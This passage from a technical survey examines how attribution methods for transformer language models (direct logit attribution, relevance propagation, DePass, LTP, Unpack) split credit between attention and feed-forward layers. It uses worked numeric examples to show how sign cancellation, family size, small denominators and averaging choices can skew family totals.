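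The study recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after feed-forward, in two models on three question-answering datasets. At the most compressed layer, the changes mentioned earlier averaged +5.4% (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%) for attention and −6.6% (−12.9% to −1.7%) for feed-forward. The two changes had opposite signs in all six combinations of model and dataset.

Direct logit attribution can't produce this result, because effective rank isn't a sum of contributions from separate vectors. But part of the pattern may follow from the choice of layer. If the most compressed layer is the one whose output has the lowest effective rank, attention and feed-forward must together lower the rank there. So if attention raises it, feed-forward must lower it by more.

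These percentages don't telescope either, because the study divides each change by the previous value. A rise of 5.4% followed by a fall of 6.6% gives a net fall of 1.6%, not 1.2%. Differences in the logarithm of effective rank would add up exactly, but the feed-forward change would still be measured from the state that attention had expanded.

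## Passing credit back to earlier components

Direct logit attribution and the stepwise split both use *writer credit*, which credits a change to the component that wrote it. *Source credit* instead passes the credit back to the components whose output that component read. For example, if a late feed-forward layer turns content that an attention head fetched into a prediction, writer credit assigns the result to feed-forward, while source credit assigns most of it to attention.

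### One run, four sets of totals

Suppose a model has vectors of length two, no normalisation and no biases, and let $w = (2, -1)$ again be the direction for "France" minus "Italy". At the last position, the embedding is $(1, 1)$ and a head adds $(2, 3)$, which it copied from "Paris". A late feed-forward layer has a single neuron that reads the second entry of the stream. That entry is $1 + 3 = 4$, so the neuron's activation is 4. Its output vector is $(0.5, 0)$, so it adds $4 \times (0.5, 0) = (2, 0)$ to the stream. The final stream is $(5, 4)$ and the logit difference is 6.

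The direct terms are 1 for the embedding, 1 for the head and 4 for the feed-forward layer. We pass the 4 back in proportion to how much each earlier component contributed to the neuron's input. The head supplied three quarters of that input and the embedding one quarter, so the head receives 3 and the embedding 1.

We can pass the head's credit of 4 back in the same way. Suppose an early feed-forward layer at "Paris" supplied three quarters of the vector the head copied, and the embedding of "Paris" supplied the rest. The layer then gets 3 and the embedding gets 1.

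| Family | Last writer | Traced through the late feed-forward layer | Traced through the head too | Traced to the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Attention | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Every column is complete, but the attention and feed-forward totals each range from 0 to 4 depending on where the tracing stops. The totals in the last column can't be used to compare the two families. A sublayer keeps none of the credit that passes through it, however much it transformed the content. Source credit is therefore useful for finding where content entered the model, but a family total based on it needs a stated stopping point.

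### Relevance propagation step by step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a common way to pass credit back. Researchers first used it in 2015 to explain image classifiers. It starts with the logit or logit difference as the output's "relevance" and works backwards one operation at a time. For a linear operation $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, Arras and colleagues give the rule

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

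Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions such as ReLU. The standard version for transformers holds attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed, so the same rule covers attention and normalisation.

In the example, the relevance of 6 splits between the two entries of the final stream, which contribute $2 \times 5 = 10$ and $-1 \times 4 = -4$. The first entry is $1 + 2 + 2$, from the embedding, the head and the feed-forward layer, so its 10 splits into 2, 4 and 4. The second entry is $1 + 3 + 0$, so its −4 splits into −1, −3 and 0. Adding these shares for each component gives the direct terms, 1, 1 and 4. The feed-forward layer's 4 then passes back to its neuron and through the activation function, and splits into 1 for the embedding and 3 for the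 head. The head now has $1 + 3 = 4$, which moves along its value vectors to "Paris".

A bias is one more input to a linear operation, so it receives a share of the credit, which isn't passed to any earlier component. If the neuron has an input bias of 1 and its output vector is shortened to $(0.4, 0)$, it still writes $(2, 0)$. Its activation is now 5, with 1 from the embedding, 3 from the head and 1 from the bias. Of the 4 units of credit, the embedding receives 0.8, the head 2.4 and the bias 0.8, so the scores of the embedding and the head add up to 5.2 instead of 6. With a bias of −1 and the output vector again adjusted to write $(2, 0)$, the bias receives −1.33 and the two scores add up to 7.33.

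Input biases have no term in direct logit attribution because they add nothing to the stream. They do have one under source credit, so the bias family can change as the tracing goes deeper. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts several backward methods as a game played from the output to the input, notes that the stabiliser $\epsilon$ also absorbs relevance. To keep a total complete, we have to include separate entries for what biases and stabilisers absorb.

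With the attention weights fixed, all of a head's credit goes to its value vectors, and queries and keys get none. A variant called AttnLRP instead splits relevance equally between the two factors wherever the model multiplies two numbers. Half of a head's credit therefore goes to the values, and the other half goes to the attention weights and then through the softmax to the queries and keys. The softmax absorbs some of this second half, as a bias would, because its output is non-zero even when all its inputs are zero. For example, if two positions both have attention scores of 0, each gets a weight of 0.5, none of which can be attributed to the scores.

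### Cutting every path once

The relevance scores at each depth of the residual stream already add up to the whole logit, apart from what biases and stabilisers absorb. A model with 36 layers has 37 depths, counting the embeddings, so adding the scores across all depths gives 37 times the logit. This is the same mistake as adding up the stream's states across depths.

The mistake is harder to notice when the scores belong to separate components. In the example without biases, the full relevance scores at the last position are 4 for the feed-forward layer, 4 for the head and 2 for the embedding. Their sum of 10 counts the feed-forward layer's 4 twice, because that 4 is also included in the scores of the components the layer read from.

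We can avoid this by drawing the run as a graph, with an arrow from each component to everything that uses its output. Full relevance scores can be added up only if every path to the output passes through exactly one of the chosen components. In the example, the head and the last token's embedding form such a set, and their scores of 4 and 2 add up to 6. Adding the feed-forward layer to the set breaks the rule, because paths from both the head and the embedding run through it. Any bias outside the set that feeds into the paths after the set needs its own entry, because a path starts at that bias too.

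We can't use full scores to compare all attention layers with all feed-forward layers, because paths that pass through both would be counted more than once. We have to cut arrows instead of choosing components. If every path crosses the cut exactly once, we can credit each crossing to the component that wrote the vector. Direct logit attribution cuts the arrows that lead into the output, and the other columns of the table show results for cuts further back.

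ALTI-Logit mixes the two kinds of credit. It traces attention's output back to the prompt's tokens but leaves feed-forward credit with the feed-forward layers. Its token scores therefore add up to the logit, apart from biases, only when the feed-forward scores are included.

### When the position vectors are missing

A path can also start at a position embedding. GPT-2 adds one to each token embedding, and a method that reports scores only for tokens leaves out the credit that belongs to it. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that this breaks the sum in models that add position vectors at the input. Their remedy is to apply the proportional rule to the addition. If a starting vector has relevance $R(z)$, its position part $P$ and token part $E$ share it, entry by entry:

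$$R(P) = \frac{P}{P + E + \epsilon}\, R(z).$$

In the example, the last token's starting vector is $(1, 1)$, and its two entries have relevance 2 and 0. If 0.75 of the first entry comes from the position and 0.25 from the token, the position receives 1.5 of the relevance. Even if position contributes nothing at "Paris", the token scores add up to 4.5 instead of 6.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. It adds no vector to the stream, so the direct logit terms are complete without it. Bakish and colleagues still give each layer's rotation a score, equal to half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. They tested the scores by masking parts of the input in order of relevance. On a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.779, position scores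 alone 0.771, and the two together 0.796 (higher is better).

Bakish and colleagues conclude that position carries a large part of the signal. However, a rotated query also depends on the token's content, so the "position" scores don't isolate position, which weakens the evidence. The improvement also depends on keeping only the positive contributions from each layer. Without this step, the combined method scored 0.759, below AttnLRP. Dropping the negative contributions also means the final scores no longer add up to the output.

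### Splitting a nonlinear function

Passing credit through a feed-forward layer requires dividing the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. If two sources contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a ReLU, its activation is $\text{ReLU}(2) = 2$. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives $3 + 0 = 3$, which doesn't match the neuron's activation.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solve this with integrated gradients, starting from a baseline of zero. For a neuron with activation function $g$ and an input $s = \sum_j c_j$, the share of source $j$ is

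$$c_j \int_0^1 g'(as)\, da = c_j\, \frac{g(s)}{s},$$

as long as $g(0) = 0$ and $s$ is not zero. The shares add up to $g(s)$. The closed form on the right shows that each source simply gets a part of the activation in proportion to its part of the input. Relevance propagation does the same when it divides the relevance in proportion and passes it unchanged through the activation function, so the two methods agree here, apart from the stabiliser.

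Kobayashi and colleagues used the split to map how much each token contributes to each position's new vector, measured by the length of that token's part. They compared the maps before and after each step and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward step changed the maps by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while normalisation changed them by 0.27 and 0.38 respectively. Feed-forward layers never mix positions, but they can strengthen what came from one token and weaken what came from another. The surrounding residual connections and normalisation partly undo this, so a map computed right after the feed-forward step may overstate that step's effect.

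Proportional shares can far exceed the credit being divided when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's input of 0.1 is the sum of 5 and −4.9, the two sources receive 50 times and −49 times the neuron's credit. The total is still correct, but if one source is an attention head and the other an earlier feed-forward layer, a neuron that hardly affected the output may dominate both the attention and feed-forward totals.

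The $\alpha\beta$ rule, another version of relevance propagation, limits this. It gives the positive contributions $\alpha$ times the neuron's credit and the negative ones $-\beta$ times, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ so that the shares add up to that credit. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the sources in this case receive 2 and −1 times the neuron's credit. However, the family totals depend on the choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

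### Carrying separate parts forward

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the vectors at some depth into parts and carries each part forward through the rest of the model, instead of passing credit back from the output. The parts might be the contributions of different tokens or the outputs of different heads.

At each normalisation, DePass divides every part by the divisor of the whole vector. At each attention block, it moves every part with the attention weights from the actual run. At each feed-forward layer, it keeps the neurons' activations fixed and divides each neuron's output among the parts. If $k_u$ is the input vector of neuron $u$ and $x_m$ is part $m$, the share of part $m$ is

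$$\alpha_m = \frac{\exp(k_u \cdot x_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(k_u \cdot x_{m'})}.$$

The shares sum to one, so the parts always add up to the model's actual vector. At the end, the dot product of each part with a token's unembedding column gives that part's contribution to the token's logit.

DePass's softmax, like the one TPA uses to divide credit among heads, gives a share even to parts that contributed nothing. Suppose a vector has 100 parts, one per token, and only one contributes to the neuron's input, with a dot product of 2. That part receives 7% of the neuron's output, and the other 99 share 93%. So even when the shares add up exactly, DePass may not have traced the content correctly.

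The one-cut rule applies to forward methods too. To score the heads of one layer, Hong and colleagues start with one part for each head and one for everything the residual connection carries past them, which together form a valid cut. Repeating this for every layer and adding up all the heads' parts doesn't give an attention total, because content that a head in layer 5 wrote and a head in layer 20 copied would count twice.

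Hong and colleagues tested DePass on prompts that contained misinformation. They trained a classifier to detect untruthful internal states, traced its output to the tokens responsible, and masked those tokens. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy on one set of factual prompts rose from 10% to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier masking method. DePass did better than that method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with common misconceptions among the answers.

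Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), a method from Jantsch and colleagues, carries the unembedding vector of the chosen token back through the model. Each component's score is the dot product of its output with the propagated vector. One backward pass scores all components. On long reading-comprehension prompts, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452.

The methods were compared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with tokens removed by setting their embeddings to zero. If a method ranks tokens well, the probability of the correct answer should stay high when only the top tokens are kept and fall sharply when only those tokens are removed. The table shows the area under the probability curve for keeping the top tokens minus the area under the curve for removing them.

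| Method | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

DePass did worse than a random order on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Averaging the attention weights from the last token beat DePass on all three datasets and came close to LTP on reading comprehension, so finding the right passage in the prompt is not a demanding test of a decomposition.

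LTP's scores also don't add up to the logit, because LTP handles the softmax as AttnLRP does. Jantsch and colleagues estimate that the softmax absorbs about 2.3% at each layer and describe this as small, but over 32 layers it compounds to a loss of about half. They also report an average residual of 0.73 at the input, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. If these figures are fractions of the logit, as seems likely, LTP's token scores miss nearly three quarters of it. (Gradient times input should miss all of it, because its scores add up to about zero after normalisation.) LTP may still rank components well, but its family totals would need a large remainder term.

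### Unpack and the paths through queries and keys

Chen and colleagues call their backward method Unpack. It starts with the direct logit terms and repeats two steps until all the credit reaches the embeddings. First, it divides a component's credit among the vectors that the component added up, one per neuron for a feed-forward layer and one per source position for a head. Then it divides each vector's share among the earlier components that produced the vector. For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its input. For a head, the credit goes back through the query, key and value in equal shares.

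Other methods weight the routes differently. The last column shows how much credit is left after following only the value route through two heads in a row, for example when one head copies what another has copied.

| Method | Value | Query | Key | Left after two value steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation with fixed weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, before softmax losses | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
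| LTP | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Unpack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

When Jantsch and colleagues varied these weights, scores for input tokens were most accurate when content routes (values and their feed-forward equivalent) received 50% to 70% of the credit. Scores for heads and neurons were most accurate when those routes received about 20%. A family total therefore depends on the choice of weights when its credit passes through several heads.

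Unpack also uses the logit direction only in the first step, where it divides the first component's credit according to what each neuron or source position added along that direction. For earlier components, it uses the direction of the component's own output, much like the projection shares for BERT. A neuron that wrote a long vector unrelated to "France" can then receive more credit than one that wrote the relevant content. Relevance propagation avoids this by recording the relevance of each vector entry separately.

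Unpack sets a minimum size for the denominator to handle contributions that cancel. It divides each contribution $r_i$ by the sum of the contributions or by 0.8 times the sum of their absolute values, whichever is larger in size, and keeps the sign of the sum. This stops the shares from growing very large, but some of the credit is lost. The minimum takes effect whenever contributions with the opposite sign to the sum make up more than a tenth of the sum of absolute values. The table shows how each rule divides a neuron's credit of 4 between contributions of +3 and −1.

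| Rule | Credit for +3 | Credit for −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | +6 | −2 | 4 |
| $\alpha\beta$ rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | +8 | −4 | 4 |
| DePass | +3.93 | +0.07 | 4 |
| Unpack | +3.75 | −1.25 | 2.5 |

Only 62.5% of the credit remains after the Unpack step, and five such steps would leave less than 10%. Chen and colleagues state that credit is conserved only up to this minimum. But they rescale the final token scores by the total positive credit, so the scores don't show how much was lost.

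Unpack is more convincing as a way to find routes. Chen and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". Earlier intervention experiments had shown that certain heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. Unpack distinguished this query route from the key route, which a direct logit term can't do. Among upstream heads outside the first layer, it found the suppressing heads 100% of the time on the query route, with a median rank of 1, and 48% of the time on the key route, with a median rank of 10.

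This test left out the first layer because its components get high credit on almost any prompt. When Chen and colleagues used similar prompts in which no name repeats, components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. A comparison prompt like this is needed to tell which components are specific to the task.

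### Do attention and feed-forward scores compose?

Multiplying the score for each token's influence on a head by the score for that head's influence on the layer's output, then adding over heads, should ideally give the same result as scoring the whole layer at once. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) tested this in *LIG* using integrated gradients in BERT-base on 1,700 sentences. Their head-to-output score covers everything after the heads, including the feed-forward layer and both normalisations.

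For each token's new vector, two lists of shares over the input tokens were compared. Both lists sum to one by construction, so their equal totals are no evidence that they divide the credit similarly. The average distance between the lists was 0.214 when the integration started with every token replaced by the token being explained, and 0.769 when it started from zero vectors. For scale, moving 15% of the credit from one token to another would produce a distance of about 0.21, and moving 54% would produce about 0.77.

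Suzuki and colleagues warn that distances from different starting points aren't comparable. The distance is larger when the integration starts from zero, probably because only the whole-layer score then includes what a token passes directly to its own new vector. The combined scores leave this out because the second step keeps the skip connection's input fixed, and in BERT this direct route carries much of the vector. When every token starts as the token being explained, the direct route doesn't change during the integration, so neither set of scores includes it. The smaller distance is therefore the fairer measure of how well the two steps combine. It still isn't zero, so even within one layer, separate scores for attention and feed-forward only approximate the whole-layer score.

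### Which method finds the right word?

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The logit difference between the two forms should depend mostly on the subject, so a good method should rank the subject highest. The table gives the average of one divided by the subject's rank, which is 1 if the subject always comes first.

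| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | n/a | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, fixed attention weights | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, although it never traces credit through the feed-forward layers. AttnLRP is best on Llama, where ALTI-Logit also gives a lot of credit to the special token at the start of the text. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar parts. A method that works well on one model family therefore needs testing on another before anyone relies on it there.

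The results also depend on correct labels. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit used the first subject in each sentence as the label, even when it belonged to a different verb. Its score for GPT-2 Small was about 0.60, compared with 0.81 here.

All of these tests check which tokens a method selects, but not how it divides credit between attention and feed-forward layers, for which there is no list of correct answers. In the small example, every column of the first table traces back to the same embeddings, so a test on tokens couldn't distinguish a correct attention total of 4 from a total of 0.

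## Signs, family size and averaging

Even with a complete list of component terms, which family contributed most depends on how we combine positive and negative terms, how many components each family has, and which tokens and prompts we average over.

### Three totals from one list

In a made-up model with two layers and two heads per layer, the logit difference between "France" and "Italy" is −1.0, so "Italy" has the higher logit.

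| Family | Component terms | Signed total | Sum of absolute values | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +2.0, −1.9, +1.5, −1.8 | −0.2 | 7.2 | 20% |
| Feed-forward | −0.6, −0.8 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 140% |
| Embedding | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 | −60% |
| All | | −1.0 | 9.2 | 100% |

A different family ranks first in each of the last three columns. The embedding has the highest signed total because it is the only family that favours "France". Attention has the largest sum of absolute values because its terms are large, even though they nearly cancel. Feed-forward has the largest share because dividing by −1.0 turns a push towards "Italy" into a positive share.

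The sum of absolute values also depends on the level of detail. If we first add up the two heads in each layer, the attention blocks contribute +0.1 and −0.3. Attention's signed total is still −0.2, but its absolute sum falls from 7.2 to 0.4, below feed-forward's 1.4. Splitting the feed-forward layers into neurons could raise their absolute sum far above 1.4. Comparing single heads with whole feed-forward layers by absolute value therefore tends to favour attention, because positive and negative neuron contributions have already cancelled within each feed-forward layer.

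### Dividing by a small total

Shares of the output become unstable when the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, as shares of a neuron's credit do. If the embedding's term were +1.5 instead of +0.6 and the feed-forward terms stayed the same, the logit difference would be −0.1 and the feed-forward share would be 1,400%. If the embedding's term were +1.7, the logit difference would be +0.1 and the share would be −1,400%.

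The pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* adds up attention's contributions to a token's logit separately for two parts of the prompt, giving $C_A$ and $C_B$, and returns $C_A/(C_A + C_B)$ as the share of part A. The contributions can have either sign, so this share can exceed 100%. For example, $C_A = 2.0$ and $C_B = -1.9$ would give part A a share of 2,000%.

Scores that divide by the difference in a model's performance on two prompts have the same problem. *Query Circuits* (2025) tested whether small subsets of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct could reproduce its performance on multiple-choice questions. The usual score divides by the difference between the full model's performance on a question and on an altered version of it. For one question this difference was only 0.12, and a subset that performed somewhat better than the full model scored 215%. Another subset scored −157%.

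Averaging shares over prompts makes this problem worse, because a single prompt with a tiny total can dominate the average. Suppose attention supplies 2.0 of a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt, and 0.5 of a logit difference of 0.1 on another. The shares are 50% and 500%, which average 275%. Adding up the logits before dividing gives 2.5 out of 4.1, or 61%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the order of dividing and averaging also changed the published score of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. The percentage recovered on a single prompt could reach the tens of thousands.

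Chen and colleagues use a minimum denominator, which would limit the size of the shares, but the shares would no longer add up to 100%. Reporting each family's positive part, negative part and net in logits is more informative.

| Family | Positive part | Negative part | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +3.5 | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Feed-forward | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Embedding | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| All | +4.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 |

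This table shows that attention had almost no net effect because large positive and negative contributions from its heads nearly cancelled. Like absolute sums, the positive and negative parts depend on the level of detail, so they need a label such as "by head".

Keeping the signs also separates components with opposite roles. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined heads that respond to the task demonstrated in a prompt's examples, and distinguished "writers", which support the correct answer, from "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and task. When heads were ranked by the absolute effect of removing them, the top-ranked heads included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers on tasks with hierarchical rules, but 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers on tasks with modular rules. Assuming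 that the top-ranked heads are the ones that solve the task would therefore be mostly wrong for the hierarchical tasks.

### How many components each family has

Language models can call external tools, such as a weather service or a translator. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how a model chooses between them. They ran a model on a request that needs one tool, replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer with its output on a request for a different tool, and measured how much the score of the original tool's first token changed. They repeated this for every such component and averaged the effects over ten pairs of tools.

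| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 272 | 1,152 |
| Feed-forward layers | 34 | 36 |
| Summed effect of all heads | 73.3 | 25.8 |
| Summed effect of all feed-forward layers | 17.8 | 3.4 |
| Attention's share of the combined sum | 80% | 88% |
| Average feed-forward layer relative to average head | 1.94 | 4.19 |
| Five strongest heads | 16.1 | 1.45 |
| Five strongest feed-forward layers | 6.8 | 1.49 |

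Attention has most of the summed effect in both models, yet an average feed-forward layer has a larger effect than an average head. Suppose a model has $n$ heads for every feed-forward layer, the average head has effect $h$, and the average feed-forward layer has $r$ times that effect. For each feed-forward layer, the heads then add $nh$ to the sum and the layer adds $rh$, so attention's share is

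$$\frac{nh}{nh + rh} = \frac{n}{n + r}.$$

Qwen has 1,152/36 = 32 heads per feed-forward layer, and its average feed-forward layer has 4.19 times the effect of its average head, so attention's share is 32/(32 + 4.19) = 88%. Gemma has 8 heads per feed-forward layer and an effect ratio of 1.94, so attention's share is 8/(8 + 1.94) = 80%. Both shares match the table. If heads and feed-forward layers had equal average effects, attention's share would be 97% in Qwen and 89% in Gemma. The two families would tie in Qwen only if an average feed-forward layer had 32 times the effect of an average head.

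Ranking models by share can also be misleading. Attention's share is higher in Qwen than in Gemma because Qwen has four times as many heads per layer, even though Qwen's heads are weaker relative to its feed-forward layers.

Wu and colleagues compare the strongest components instead of the sums, because a model with more heads would have a larger sum. This reason holds for absolute values but not for signed direct logit terms, which add up to the same block total however many heads there are. Effects measured by replacing one component at a time aren't guaranteed to add up this way.

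The description of the totals doesn't make clear whether effects with opposite signs cancel. This could matter for feed-forward, because in a separate experiment the last feed-forward layer tended to lower the score of whichever tool the model was about to name. Replacing that layer's output with its output from a run on another request widened the gap between the two tools' scores by 24% in both models, whereas most replacements would narrow it. The layer's effect would reduce the feed-forward total if signs are kept, but increase it if absolute values are summed.

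The same experiment also allows a comparison without the size effect, because it replaced the output of a whole attention or feed-forward block, and each layer has one of each. At the last token of the prompt, replacing the attention output in layer 23 of Gemma changed the gap between the tools by 44%, compared with 2% for the feed-forward output. In layer 24 of Qwen, the figures were 41% and 3%. Attention is therefore much stronger than feed-forward in this layer of Qwen when we compare whole blocks, although the two look about equal in Qwen among the five strongest components. Wu and colleagues report only a few layers, so these figures don't cover the whole model.

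The best measure depends on the question:

- A signed sum shows how much of the output a family supplied, provided that the terms add up to the output.
- An average shows what to expect from a typical component, which helps when deciding where to look more closely. It treats a head and a feed-forward layer as equal units, although a head usually has far fewer parameters.
- Top sets of equal size show whether the strongest individual components are heads or feed-forward layers.

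Comparing top sets doesn't entirely remove the effect of family size. Five is 0.4% of Qwen's heads but 14% of its feed-forward layers, so the top heads are a much more selective group. The top five heads also account for only 6% of the summed attention effect in Qwen, compared with 22% in Gemma, so they can't represent Qwen's attention as a whole.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* reports that, across 50 small models, the second feed-forward layer's average absolute contribution was 7.5 times that of an individual head and 3.2 times that of the first feed-forward layer. This comparison can't show what the heads add up to. The separate result that all the heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits is better evidence that feed-forward layers dominate in these models. However, variance measures only what changes between inputs, so a family that adds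 the same large amount every time would account for none of it.

### Averages over tokens and prompts

An average can be zero even if a component matters on every prompt. Suppose "France" is the correct answer on half the prompts and "Italy" on the other half, and a head always adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer. Its average term for "France" minus "Italy" is zero. Measuring the correct answer minus the wrong one gives an average of +2. The terms can still cancel if the head raises this difference on some prompts and lowers it on others, so the spread is worth reporting too.

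Cancellation can also happen within a prompt when a method adds up a component's scores across token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for connections between components in GPT-2 Small. They ranked the connections twice, once after adding up absolute scores over all positions and once after letting the signs cancel within each prompt. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Applying the same rule to different subsets of the prompts changed the top 1% by only 3.9%.

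They found a similar problem with summing over positions, which can rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a single large effect. Ranking by the largest score at any position instead of the sum changed the top 1% of connections by 17.5%, compared with a 3.6% difference between subsets of the prompts.

Overall cancellation may still be modest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) checked five models and found that signed sums over positions kept 87% to 93% of the summed absolute scores. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution was at the position where the model made its prediction, which limits how much other positions can cancel. The two studies don't conflict, because a particular connection can have a large loss even when the overall loss is small.

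Frequent kinds of token dominate an average over every token in a text. In an invented example, 90% of the tokens are common words, where attention contributes +0.5 and feed-forward +1.0. The other 10% are names, where attention contributes +4.0 and feed-forward contributes 0. The average over all tokens is 0.85 for attention and 0.90 for feed-forward, so the families look almost equal. Giving common words and names equal weight changes the averages to 2.25 for attention and 0.50 for feed-forward. Both weightings are valid, but the separate results for common words and names are more useful than either average.

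Haklay and colleagues group tokens by their role, such as the subject of the sentence, to compare the same role across prompts of different lengths. They add up the scores within each group and then average over prompts. This keeps different roles separate, but positive and negative scores can still cancel within a group, and a three-token subject contributes three times as many scores as a one-token subject.

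### When a model uses a forbidden word

Comparing two groups of prompts can be more informative than averaging over either one. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. For example, the model had to name the capital of France without using "Paris". A prompt counts as a failure if the model's most likely answer contains the forbidden word.

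Without the ban, the forbidden word had an average probability of 0.80 on prompts where the model failed to avoid it and 0.39 on prompts where it succeeded. Averaging over all prompts would have mixed the effect of failing with the effect of how obvious the answer was, so Rana compared prompts on which the word had a similar probability without the ban. The table gives direct terms for the forbidden word's logit under the ban, on prompts where the word's probability without the ban was at least 0.8.

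| Last layer only | Feed-forward | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (465 prompts) | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 |
| Failures (438 prompts) | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 |
| Difference | +2.77 | +0.40 | +3.17 |

These figures cover only layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers (numbered from zero). A family total for the whole model would have to include every layer, and Rana found that failures and successes diverged across layers 22 to 27, not just in the last one.

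This layer pushes strongly towards the forbidden word even when the model obeys, so the feed-forward term of +12.43 doesn't explain the failures by itself. Compared with obedient cases, feed-forward in failures pushes 2.77 harder towards the word and attention pushes 0.40 less against it, so feed-forward supplies 87% of the difference at this layer. Without the ban, the two groups of prompts had nearly identical contributions.

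The contrast also cancels any uniform shift in the logits that is the same size in both groups, but each prompt still has its own divisor, which can affect the comparison. Part of the gap also follows from the definition of failure, because a word the model outputs as its answer must have a high logit compared with the alternatives. The contrast is therefore better evidence of where the gap arises than of its existence.

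Another of Rana's averages depends on the mix of prompts. In 250 prompts, Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the stream from the run without the ban. In failures, doing this in the last two layers lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.11 to 0.14 on average. Rana concludes that the ban had primed the model to use the word. But replacing the stream after the last layer restores the prediction made without the ban, and the sample gave equal weight to five ranges of starting probability. Among all 2,500 prompts, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 in failures where it started below 0.2, and lowered it by 0.19 in failures where it started at 0.8 or more. The average therefore has the wrong sign for the high-probability failures, which are the most common kind.

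### Scaling attributions summed over a dataset

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) had to compare connections that matter on very different numbers of tokens. They split the weight matrices of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into simple pieces called subcomponents. On each token, a subcomponent has an activation $a$ and a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1, which is a trained estimate of whether the model needs the subcomponent on that token.

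To measure how much a source subcomponent $s$ influences a later target $t$, they multiply the derivative of the target's activation by the source's activation and importance. They then add up the results over all tokens in the dataset (and, for some connections within attention, over all pairs of positions):

$$A(s \to t) = \sum \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\, a_s\, g_s.$$

This sum favours sources that are active often. A source that contributes 2 on each of 10 tokens gets 20, while one that contributes 0.1 on each of 1,000 tokens gets 100. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore scale the sum:

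$$\hat{A}(s \to t) = \frac{A(s \to t)}{\left(\sum g_s\right)\cdot \text{RMS}(a_t)}.$$

Dividing by the source's total importance gives roughly its average effect per token where the source matters. If the importance is 1 on all the tokens in the example, the two sources score 2 and 0.1, which reverses their order. Dividing by the root mean square of the target's activation puts targets with large and small activations on a similar scale.

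The scaled values are suitable for comparing single connections, but their sum isn't a meaningful family total because each source has its own divisor. To get a total for attention or feed-forward, we would add up the unscaled attributions to one target and then apply a single divisor. Even that total could fall short of the target's activation, because a source with zero importance adds nothing to the total even if it contributed to the activation.

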